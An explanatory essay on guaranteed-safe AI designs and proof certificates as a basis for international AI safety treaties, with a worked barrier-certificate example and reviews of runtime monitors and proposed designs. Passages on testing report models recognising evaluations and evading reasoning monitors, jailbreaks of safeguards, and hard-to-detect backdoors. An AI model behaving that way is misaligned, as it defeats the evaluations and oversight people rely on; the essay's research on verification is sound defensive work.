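# Guaranteed-safe AI designs as a basis for international safety certification

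## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and why might a treaty need it?

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of AI designs in which the developer backs the claim that a system is safe with a mathematical argument that others can check for themselves. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Most of their paper is about engineering, but they also suggest that such arguments could help parties who distrust one another coordinate on AI, much as the ability to check nuclear activities helped states conclude nuclear treaties.

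Suppose two rival states agree to run only safe AI systems. Each has powerful systems, expects the other to cheat if it would benefit, and doesn't want to hand over its secrets. If State A announces that its newest system is safe, State B has little reason to take its word. A's test results would be somewhat better evidence, but A chose the tests and ran them. If A let B send its own testers, they would learn only how the system behaved in the situations they thought to try. B could instead ask for a proof that the system is safe.

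In arms control, verification means finding out whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it. A handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how states monitor the activities that an agreement limits, decide whether each party is complying, and settle disputes. Verification can succeed without making cheating impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets the goal of making violations vastly more expensive, so that a forbidden training run takes, for instance, more than a hundred times as long, even for states that might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

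Certification is a formal finding, which all parties to the treaty accept, that a particular AI system meets the agreed safety conditions. The certifier needs evidence about the system. In behavioural testing, people run the system on chosen inputs and watch what it does. Red-teaming is a hostile form of this testing in which they try to provoke bad behaviour. In formal verification, people prove mathematically that the system has a stated property in all the cases the proof covers. For example, a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, which is too many to test them all, but a proof based on the program's text can cover every pair.

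### What a clean test record leaves open

Testing finds real faults, which developers fix, but passing a finite set of tests does not prove that a system is safe. If two systems behave identically on every test, one could be safe on all inputs while the other is dangerous on a single untested input. An inspector who has only the test records cannot tell them apart. The number of untested inputs is also enormous. If a model reads text in units from a list of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible prompts just twenty units long.

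To draw conclusions about the untested cases, the inspector has to add an assumption, usually that the test cases are a fair random sample of what the system will meet in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The support for that conclusion is fairly weak, because a car that fails on average exactly once per million miles still has about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. Reaching 95% confidence takes roughly three million failure-free miles. By the same arithmetic, a treaty aimed at a catastrophe that might happen once in a billion uses would need three billion failure-free trials. Even those would count only while the assumption held, and ordinary changes can break it. For example, human drivers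 may start to drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them.

Testing fails in a worse way if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights a finding from OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that the predecessor was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without any outward sign.

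The pattern appeared at least a year earlier. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown such awareness in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, mostly when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but saw the result as an urgent reason to make its scenarios more realistic.

Researchers disagree about how much to read into this. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they often cannot tell whether a model is really aware of its situation or is recalling test material from its training. The same review relays a comparison between research on scheming AI and the ape-language studies of the 1970s, whose lesson was that people see human-like strategy too readily. These are good reasons not to call GPT-6.2 Astra a schemer, but they do little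 to make the test score more reliable. The inspector's inference depends on the model's behaviour in the test being a fair sample of its behaviour in use, and it is not a fair sample if the model has either detected the test or memorised it.

In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explaining that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues more broadly that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model can fail. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

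Rivals face two further problems. The first is getting enough access to test a model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the model's safeguards, with six hours of expert work. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly run the tests that would have confirmed this for the final version. A friendly government working with a willing company ended up relying on the company's word, and a hostile government could hardly expect better. The second problem is sabotage. A builder can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger.

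Testing is still useful, and advocates of proof agree. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call passing evaluations for known risks necessary but not sufficient.

### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe (GS) AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which they obtain from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, often as an upper limit on the probability of a defined harm. The verifier is the procedure that establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

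Ben Goldhaber, one of the paper's co-authors, used electricity supply as an example in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An AI system draws up plans for running part of a power grid. The world model would describe how the grid responds to each switching decision. The specification would set the limits the grid must stay within, and the verifier would have to show that a plan had, say, no more than a one-in-a-million chance of breaching them. Without a world model, the verifier could only establish facts about the AI's outputs, such as that a certain command never follows a certain reading. It could not show that the lights would stay on, which is what people care about.

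The definition adds a condition for each component:

- The specification should encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier must give a quantitative assurance that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model should cover all the potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

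If the verifier can establish that an AI system's outputs meet the specification, the guarantee holds even if no one understands how the system works. This matters for a treaty because State B may never get to examine State A's model closely.

The word "guaranteed" covers more than a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. It also covers a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, and even an estimate of such a bound that becomes correct only as the verifier uses more and more computing power. The paper grades verifiers on a scale from no guarantee at all to a proof short enough for people to read. An engineer may find the estimate useful, but a rival state probably would not, because it has to decide on a particular day whether the other side has complied, and the estimate may still be wrong then.

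The ambition comes from older branches of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, and engineers can now state in advance what load a bridge will bear. Nora Ammann, another co-author, told The Cognitive Revolution that AI should meet similar expectations. The comparison is somewhat generous to GS AI, because bridge builders could rely on a mature physics of loads and materials, and nobody has an equally settled theory of how a general-purpose AI system affects the people and institutions around it.

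GS AI grew out of several separate proposals. Christian Szegedy proposed in 2020 that machines should translate the mathematical literature into formal language and learn to reason from it. Jeannette Wing wrote on trustworthy AI in 2021. In 2022, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues set out principles for verified AI, and Stuart Russell argued for AI that is provably beneficial to people. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted hardware that runs only code carrying a proof of its compliance. Yoshua Bengio's "cautious scientist" would infer a range of possible theories about the world from data, to avoid being confidently wrong. David Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI relied on a gatekeeper that lets an AI act only within limits for which someone has checked a certificate. Safeguarded AI became a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, which has since changed the programme's course.

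At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, four of these people, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple, recognised how much they had in common. This was a key cause of the 2024 paper, according to its acknowledgements. The paper has seventeen authors, who do not all agree on how to build the components. They trace the three-part structure to a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

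### The argument about treaties

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that GS AI can produce proof certificates verifying that a given solution meets specifications all the parties can audit, which requires minimal trust among them. A proof certificate is a file containing the evidence for a guarantee. The researchers add that scholars and practitioners of international relations know this kind of low-trust verification is critical to coordination. For example, several nuclear treaties were ratified, to a significant extent, because each party could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes.

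So little trust is needed because checking a proof is quick and mechanical, even if finding it was extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only 300 lines long. State B could write such a program itself and run it on its own computers to check A's certificate. It would not matter if a dishonest engineer or an untrusted AI system had produced the proof, because a sound checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

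History gives the nuclear comparison some support. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe enough threat can bring even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly fast, but adds that they may do so only if they can verify each other's compliance. Verification was not enough on its own, however. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) examines disputes under three missile and nuclear arms treaties (the ABM Treaty, START and the INF Treaty) and concludes that success in resolving them often depended more on politics than on technology. The most important factor was whether the parties were committed to arms control as a way of protecting themselves. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a report from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, says a successful system has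 to be feasible, effective and acceptable to all parties. Of these three requirements, a proof certificate mainly addresses effectiveness.

So the paragraph on treaties depends on three claims, and any one of them could fail while the others held.

Guaranteed-safe AI requires someone to produce a proof of safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accurate world models, precise specifications and verification at scale are all difficult. Finding proofs has since become much less of an obstacle. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification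 of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But even a strong prover needs an exact statement to prove. The Riemann hypothesis has had one since 1859, while "This system will not cause a catastrophe" has not yet been stated exactly.

A valid certificate shows that a described system meets a written specification within a model of the world. State A's rival, State B, must also be able to check that the described system is the one running in State A's data centres, that the world model leaves out nothing important, and that State A has no undeclared systems. Nuclear inspectors face similar questions, but they have physical material to measure and account for.

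Both states also have to accept the performance, time or money that safety takes away, which engineers call a "safety tax". A high tax tempts everyone to skip the safety. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the tax on GS AI to fall with use, because developers must repeat thorough tests for each new system, whereas good specifications and proof methods, once they exist, would be reusable for the next one. They give no measurements to support this. They also leave out the loss that worries governments most, which is the advantage a state gives up if its certified systems turn out weaker than the uncertified ones it could have built. A government that expects to fall behind has a reason to refuse the treaty even if it finds no fault in the mathematics.

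## How does a proof about an AI system work?

For example, an AI controller might manage a machine that keeps a running count of its faults. At each step, the count rises by 1 with probability 0.2 or falls by 1 with probability 0.8. If the count reaches 0, the machine stops safely and the run ends, but if it reaches 10, the machine fails dangerously. Each run starts with 3 faults, and the developer wants to prove that the chance of reaching 10 is at most one in 10,000.

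Here the probabilities and the rules for 0 and 10 make up the world model, and the limit of one in 10,000 is the safety specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the components more formally in an appendix. A policy takes the history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than a single distribution, because the right probabilities may be unknown. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if it falls within a permitted range.

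They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if developers managed to build it. The three scales are independent, so entries in the same row of this table are not equivalent.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
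| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, as a black-box AI interprets it | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomly chosen contents |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks that recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
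| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Coverage of every input, if the verifier runs for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Eventual full coverage, starting where failures seem likeliest |
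| 8 | | | Eventual full coverage, with a formula for how much remains |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

### World models and specifications

A black-box simulator can predict the effects of a controller's actions, but nobody can inspect its assumptions. Level 3 is probably the lowest level that a rival state could accept, because that state's experts could examine the causal claims one by one. At Level 4, someone has proved that the model allows everything the laws of physics allow, so a proof that holds for everything the model allows also holds in reality. A developer reaches Level 5 by proving something that does not depend on the world, for example that a program never issues a certain command, whatever readings it receives.

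One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because their examples include epidemic simulators, which nobody has derived from physics. Researchers also dispute whether anyone could build an adequate model for a general-purpose AI.

The fault counter's limit is a Level 3 specification. Engineers routinely write such rules, for instance to stop robots from colliding. A system can fully satisfy a specification, unlike an open-ended goal. A controller told to keep faults as low as possible would always have a reason to reduce them further, whereas one that has met a limit of one in 10,000 has nothing more to gain. Specifications can also refer to what would have happened otherwise. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), an early plan for the ARIA programme,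 gives the example of a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

At Level 4, a neural network decides whether a concept such as "injured" applies to a physical state. The logic around the network is exact, but the proof is only as reliable as the network's classifications. At Level 2, the whole specification is a sentence that a black-box AI interprets, and two countries' AIs might well interpret it differently.

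### What a verifier can establish

Verifiers at Levels 1 to 5 run increasingly ingenious tests. A Level 6 verifier has an asymptotic guarantee, meaning it would cover every possible input if it ran for ever.

Suppose such a verifier estimates the fault counter's risk by simulating runs. The true risk in this world model is about 0.00006, so there is a 94% chance that a thousand simulated runs will include no failures and the estimate will be zero. The estimate will approach the true risk over millions of runs, but the asymptotic guarantee doesn't show that it is too low after a thousand. Level 7 verifiers start where failures seem most likely, so they should find faults sooner, but their guarantees have the same limitation.

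Level 8 adds a formula for how much the verifier has not yet covered. For simulated runs, a standard statistical rule provides a similar measure. After a thousand runs without a failure, the risk is below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. The rule assumes fair sampling, which is doubtful for real-world tests but safe here because the verifier draws the random cases itself. The formula may still show that the verifier has covered very little, but the inspector would at least know this and could refuse to sign. For example, a machine that tried a billion billion prompts per second for a year would get through about 3 × 10^25 of the 10^100 possible prompts that are twenty units long.

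A Level 9 verifier produces a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. At Level 10, people can also read and check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong. Verifiers at these levels can stop at a known time with a statement that is already true. They add that Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the short program that checks them.

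The ARIA programme was less strict. In 2024 Dalrymple widened its aims to include Level 7 estimates, provided that the method also searched for worst cases. He was unsure whether full proofs would be feasible, so the programme also explored a weaker certificate, a log of a randomised calculation. Others would check that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source and that each step was valid. This would stop State A from repeating the calculation until it got a favourable answer, though the result of an honest calculation could still be wrong.

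### A certificate worked in full

To prove the fault counter's limit, the developer supplies a function V that gives every fault count a score:

V(x) = 4^(x−10)

Each additional fault multiplies the score by 4. The score is 1 at the unsafe count of 10 faults and 4^−7, or 1/16,384, at the starting count of 3.

From any count between 1 and 9, the score becomes four times as large with probability 0.2 and a quarter as large with probability 0.8. The average score after one step is therefore

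0.2 × 4V + 0.8 × V/4 = 0.8V + 0.2V = V

So the score does not grow on average. At 0 the count stays where it is, and so does the score.

If 16,384 runs all start with 3 faults, their scores add up to 1 at the start. Since the average score never grows, the expected total never rises above 1. Every run that has reached 10 faults adds 1 to the total, and no run adds less than 0, so on average at most one run in 16,384 can have reached 10. The chance of a dangerous failure is therefore at most 4^−7, about 0.0000610, which is within the limit of one in 10,000. This certified bound holds for runs of any length and is close to the exact risk of 0.0000601.

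*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule behind this example. If V is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not grow on average anywhere else, then its value at any state is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. Engineers call such a function a barrier certificate, and mathematicians call a process that does not grow on average a supermartingale.

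State B can check V in a few minutes with a pocket calculator. It calculates nine averages, one for each count from 1 to 9, and then looks at the values at 0, 3 and 10.

To come up with V, the developer might guess that some power will work and try a number b in place of 4. The average score after one step is then 0.2b + 0.8/b times the old score. This factor is at most 1 only if b is between 1 and 4. Choosing 2 gives a valid but weaker bound of 2^−7, about 0.008. Choosing 5 would give a much smaller bound, 0.000013, but State B's checker would reject it because the score would grow by 16% per step on average.

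### Neural certificates

In a system with many continuous quantities, such as voltages and speeds, people usually cannot guess a formula for V. Researchers can instead train a neural network to serve as V. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised plan of May 2026, calls such neural certificates a promising approach for systems like a power grid with a neural controller, where an ordinary proof may be infeasible. She argues that checking such a certificate takes far less work than finding one.

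Abate and colleagues find neural certificates by alternating between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a small network on sampled states. It penalises the network wherever V is below 1 at an unsafe state or grows on average at any other state. It also pushes down the value of V at the start, which will become the certified bound. The verifier then searches all states, including those the learner never sampled, for one where the conditions fail. If it finds one, it adds that state to the learner's samples and training resumes. If it proves there are none, the network is a valid certificate, however unreliable the training was. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the method to systems that change continuously, such as a pendulum that a neural network keeps upright.

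Abate and colleagues tried their method on 17 small programs. In one, a robot starts at position 10 on a line and moves either 2 units back or 1 unit forward at each step, with equal probability. It is in danger beyond position 100. An older method, which could use only straight-line functions, gave a bound of 0.099 on the risk, and a network with three neurons lowered it to about 0.027. Both bounds are valid but far too pessimistic. The function 1.618^(x−100), which has the same form as the fault counter's V, also meets all the conditions and puts the risk below one in a billion billion. The network could not match this bound because three simple neurons produce a function made of a few straight pieces, which cannot fit such a steep curve.

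A treaty with a 1% limit would thus have rejected an extremely safe robot until someone found a better certificate. Failure to certify a system is only weak evidence that it is dangerous.

The measured times only partly support the claim that checking a proof is much faster than finding one. When the learner could only sample a program's behaviour, learning took longer than checking for 16 of the 17 programs. For a robot walking beside a cliff, learning took 135 seconds and checking took 19. When the learner could also use the program's source code, learning became much faster, and checking took longer than learning for 7 of the 16 programs the method solved.

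The verifier in these experiments was a general-purpose logic solver, which is much larger than a checker of a few hundred lines and therefore harder to trust. If State B does not want to trust the solver, the solver has to write out a proof that a simpler program can check. Formats for such proofs exist, and Dalrymple hoped that the ARIA programme's proof language would combine them with barrier certificates.

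### When the world differs from the model

Suppose the fault counter's true probability of a rise is 0.3, perhaps because the machine has aged. The chance of reaching 10 is then about 0.0024, some 40 times the certified bound. V now grows by 37.5% per step on average, so the certificate's main condition no longer holds for the real machine. The proof still contains no error, and State B's checker would still accept it, because the checker compares V with the world model and takes no readings from the machine.

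A much smaller error would violate the specification. The risk stays within one in 10,000 only while the probability of a rise is below about 0.21, so the developer has a margin of roughly one percentage point.

The developer can repair the certificate by proving the claim for every probability of a rise up to 0.3. The new function is

V(x) = (7/3)^(x−10)

If the probability of a rise is p, the average score after one step is (9 + 40p)/21 times the old score. This factor is 1 when p is 0.3 and smaller when p is lower, so V does not grow on average for any p in the range. The certified bound is now (3/7)^7, about 0.0027. Because the argument applies to each step separately, it also holds if p changes from step to step, as long as p never exceeds 0.3.

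The extra protection raises the bound to 0.0027, which is 27 times the limit of one in 10,000, so the controller no longer passes. The developer has to justify a narrower range or build a better controller, unless the parties agree to accept more risk.

Proving a claim for a whole range of cases is the standard way to handle Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which no one can assign a probability. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the method as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks the worst probabilities that the range allows. The answer depends on whether nature's earlier choices restrict its later ones. If nature can choose afresh at every step, it is generally a stronger opponent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The world model would list a set of things that people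 might do, and the proof would have to hold for each of them.

The Bayesian alternative is to assign a probability to each possible model. If there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.2 and a 10% chance that it is 0.3, the overall risk is about 0.0003, most of it from the less likely model. Rival states would have to agree on the 90%, and either might suspect the other of choosing a convenient number. If they use a range of rates instead, they need to agree only on its upper end.

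Inspectors could set the upper end of the range from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction that shares its title with the survey by Suilen and colleagues, describes ranges that include every probability consistent with past observations. If inspectors record 1,000 changes in the fault count and 200 are rises, the usual 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.225, which gives a certified bound of 0.00017, still above the limit. A 95% interval also misses the true value about one time in twenty, a far bigger risk than the one in 10,000 that the proof is about. To support a claim about rare failures, inspectors need either much more data or a strong theoretical reason to believe the range.

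A range protects only against errors that someone thought to include. For other errors, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a rule. If the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a proof that the system meets its specification over n steps supports a confidence of only (1−e)^n that it will do so in reality. With an error rate of one in a million, that confidence is 99.9% over a thousand steps but about 37% over a million. The other 63% is the chance that the model has been wrong at some point, after which the proof supports no conclusion either way. For the fault counter, the same error rate would add as much risk as the whole certified bound after about 60 steps.

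Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a closely related theorem. If the one-step probabilities of two models match to within e, the probabilities they give to any outcome over k steps differ by at most 1−(1−e)^k. Bian and Abate show that no general bound can be tighter, and *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) confirms this. They warn that the bound fails under a simpler definition of "match" that other researchers have used, because the two models can then disagree completely after two steps, however small e is.

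Because the theorem covers every possible pair of models, its bound can be very loose for a particular pair. A change in the fault counter's rate from 0.2 to 0.3 is an error of 0.1 per step. Over 20 steps, the theorem allows a difference of up to 88 percentage points between the two models, while the repaired certificate shows that the risk stays below 0.3%. Developers can therefore get a much tighter bound by stating which parts of a model might be wrong, and by how much.

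### Monitors, backup controllers and expiry dates

A proof cannot reveal errors in the world model it relies on, so Dalrymple and colleagues want operators to watch for signs of error while the system runs, which is called runtime monitoring. Ammann includes it in the ARIA programme as an additional layer of defence that checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the model.

One kind of monitor tests the certificate directly. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that needs no model of the world. It records V at every step and keeps a tally of evidence, which starts at 1 and grows when V keeps rising. If V does not grow on average, Ville's inequality guarantees that the tally has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who stops the system at 20 will therefore raise a false alarm in at most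 5% of runs.

In the simplest version, the tally is V divided by its starting value. For the fault counter with its original certificate, the tally is 16 at a count of 5 and 64 at a count of 6, so the alarm sounds at 6. About 15 runs in a thousand will set it off if the rate is 0.2, as certified, and about 73 if the rate is 0.3. A single alarm is weak evidence that the model is wrong, but an inspector who counted alarms over a few hundred runs would probably notice the error.

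A backup system has to take over after an alarm, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the main system to a safe state. Dalrymple adds that the backup should have stronger guarantees over a wider variety of situations, even if it performs the task less well. Suppose a slow but careful backup takes over the fault counter at 6 and keeps the probability of a rise at 0.1 from then on. Even if the main controller's true rate is 0.3, the overall risk falls to about 0.00001, below the original certified bound. That figure depends on the 0.1 being correct, so the parties would have to examine the backup's world model just as carefully.

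Cao and colleagues tested the combination on a robot arm controlled by a pre-trained neural network. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When alarms triggered a protective stop that locked the joints, the arm left the workspace in 19. None of the runs without faults set off an alarm. The researchers got this result with a threshold that made early alarms easier, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, 40 runs ended outside the workspace.

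Some failures happened too fast for the monitor to gather enough evidence. In the worst cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps. The fault counter cannot fail this suddenly, because it has to pass through 6 before it reaches 10. The robot was also easy to protect because an arm with locked joints is safe, whereas operators of a power grid have no equivalent of the brake.

Another approach is to do part of the proof while the system runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes repeatedly checking whether a neural certificate holds for a short period ahead, so the verifier may not have to cover every possible state in advance.

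Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier and keeps n small in the rule about model error. But renewal helps only if someone re-examines the world model. A thousand consecutive certificates of a thousand steps each, all based on the same unexamined model, cover a million steps, which brings the confidence back to 37%.

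The certified period can also be too short. Starting from 3, the fault count needs at least seven steps to reach 10, so any controller would qualify for a six-step certificate, even one that adds a fault at every step. To prevent this, the specification can also require the system to end each period in a state from which it could be certified again, for example with no more than 3 faults.

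## Which designs have been proposed, and what would each certify?

The fault counter is small enough for one person to describe, certify and check. For larger systems, researchers have proposed designs that split this work among people, AI systems and checking programs. What these designs certify ranges from a controller and the power grid around it to the answer to a single question. A foreign inspector needs to know what a certificate covers and whose unchecked work it relies on.

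### ARIA's gatekeeper

Dalrymple's 2024 plan for the ARIA programme gives frontier models most of the work of building a safe system. For a power grid, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Grid experts and AI assistants write the world model. The assistants extract data from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers, propose equations, and compare them with measurements from the grid. People discuss and correct each part, much as programmers review each other's code.
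2. Teams of people audit the model, since every later step treats it as the truth about the grid. The people whom the system would affect help to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the experts turn that decision into a specification.
3. Engineers adapt a copy of a frontier model into a controller. To make it easier to verify, they may cut out parts of the network or train a smaller network to imitate it. Whenever the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, they add that situation to the training data.
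4. Another adapted copy of the frontier model searches for a proof certificate. If a proof fails, the checker returns an error message or a counterexample, and the search continues.
5. Once the checker accepts a certificate, people decide whether to put the controller to work. They also give it a monitor and a backup controller.

A typical certificate would state that if a given condition holds now, the probability of some later event is within a certain range. For example, it might state that if no more than two power lines are down at noon, the chance of a blackout before one o'clock is at most one in a million. This would cover one controller on one grid for one hour, but not the frontier models that helped to build the controller, which may be unsafe in other uses. If State A showed State B such a certificate, State B would learn nothing from it about State A's other uses of those models.

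Dalrymple planned to keep much of the machine-learning research private, within a single British organisation. A foreign inspector could accept this, since State B can check the finished proof itself.

The world model is a bigger problem because no program can check it for missing hazards in the same way. The AI assistant, the proof searcher and the controller may also be built from the same frontier model. A hidden flaw in that model could then produce both an omission in the world model and a controller that exploits the omission. State B would want its own experts to audit the world model, preferably with AI systems that State A had no part in training.

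The inspector also has to know that the software on the grid computes the same function as the network in the proof. Dalrymple listed a tool for this only as a "stretch goal".

For early demonstrations, he looked for areas where scientists already agree on how things work and can measure them easily, and where the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts. Power grids, telephone networks and supply chains fit this description, but the general-purpose frontier systems that a treaty would mostly cover do not. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning track, which was supposed to develop the proof search and the controllers.

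### Proofs from the chip upwards

A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems it is applied to. State A could run the original frontier model without one. Under the design that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023, the chips themselves would prevent this.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" defines a provably compliant system as any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. It builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain rules. The chip or operating system checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. "Provable contracts" extend the idea to physical actions, so that a drone, for example, would check a proof before taking off. Further contracts would govern changes to the rules, perhaps by requiring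 a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe how requiring safety proofs could stop a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a deadly virus. Data-centre chips would run AI programs only if they had a safety certificate, and a certified biochemical AI would produce only designs it could prove safe for people. DNA synthesis machines and the drones meant to release the virus would also require a proof. The attackers would have to defeat several independent checks. But each check needs its own specification, and a molecule that is safe for people is far harder to define than a valid password.

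A system can satisfy a simple specification and still be insecure. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that, for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock with that code could satisfy the specification even though the code is easy to guess.

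The design also needs verifiable programs. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to complete it. AI would also discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. They expect the finished programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify easily. An AI system could write the program directly, or researchers could use mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of trained networks, to extract an algorithm that a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code.

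Since 2023, two leading interpretability teams have moved away from the kind of research that extraction would need. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how neural networks work. It has since turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need other ways to catch misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

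Other researchers are still hopeful about understanding networks in detail. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises work by the company Goodfire, which argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. When Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a model, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for understanding roughly what a model is doing. However, a proof would also have to cover the rare inputs on which the removed activations matter, and an average does not show how badly the model does on those.

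Two teams' change of priorities doesn't show that extraction is impossible. But Tegmark and Omohundro expected advances in both automated proof and interpretability to make their design feasible soon. So far automated proof has come much closer to what they hoped for, which favours programs that AI writes directly. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale.

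A state could therefore get proof-carrying programs for many tasks that ordinary code can do, but not for tasks such as translation and conversation, where, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, learned systems outperform anything people know how to code. As a fallback for these tasks, they propose letting an inscrutable network recommend actions but requiring a proof that each action is safe.

State B could check the programs' proofs itself, but it would have to trust whoever made the chips. A chip's proof covers its design, and a manufacturer or saboteur can produce a chip that departs from that design. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore go too far when they compare the chips' guarantees to laws of physics, which would make running a forbidden program like building a perpetual-motion machine.

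### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would learn from data what causes harm, so the developer would not have to write a complete safety rule in advance. It is non-agentic, meaning it makes predictions but does not pursue goals. When a separate AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, to develop the design.

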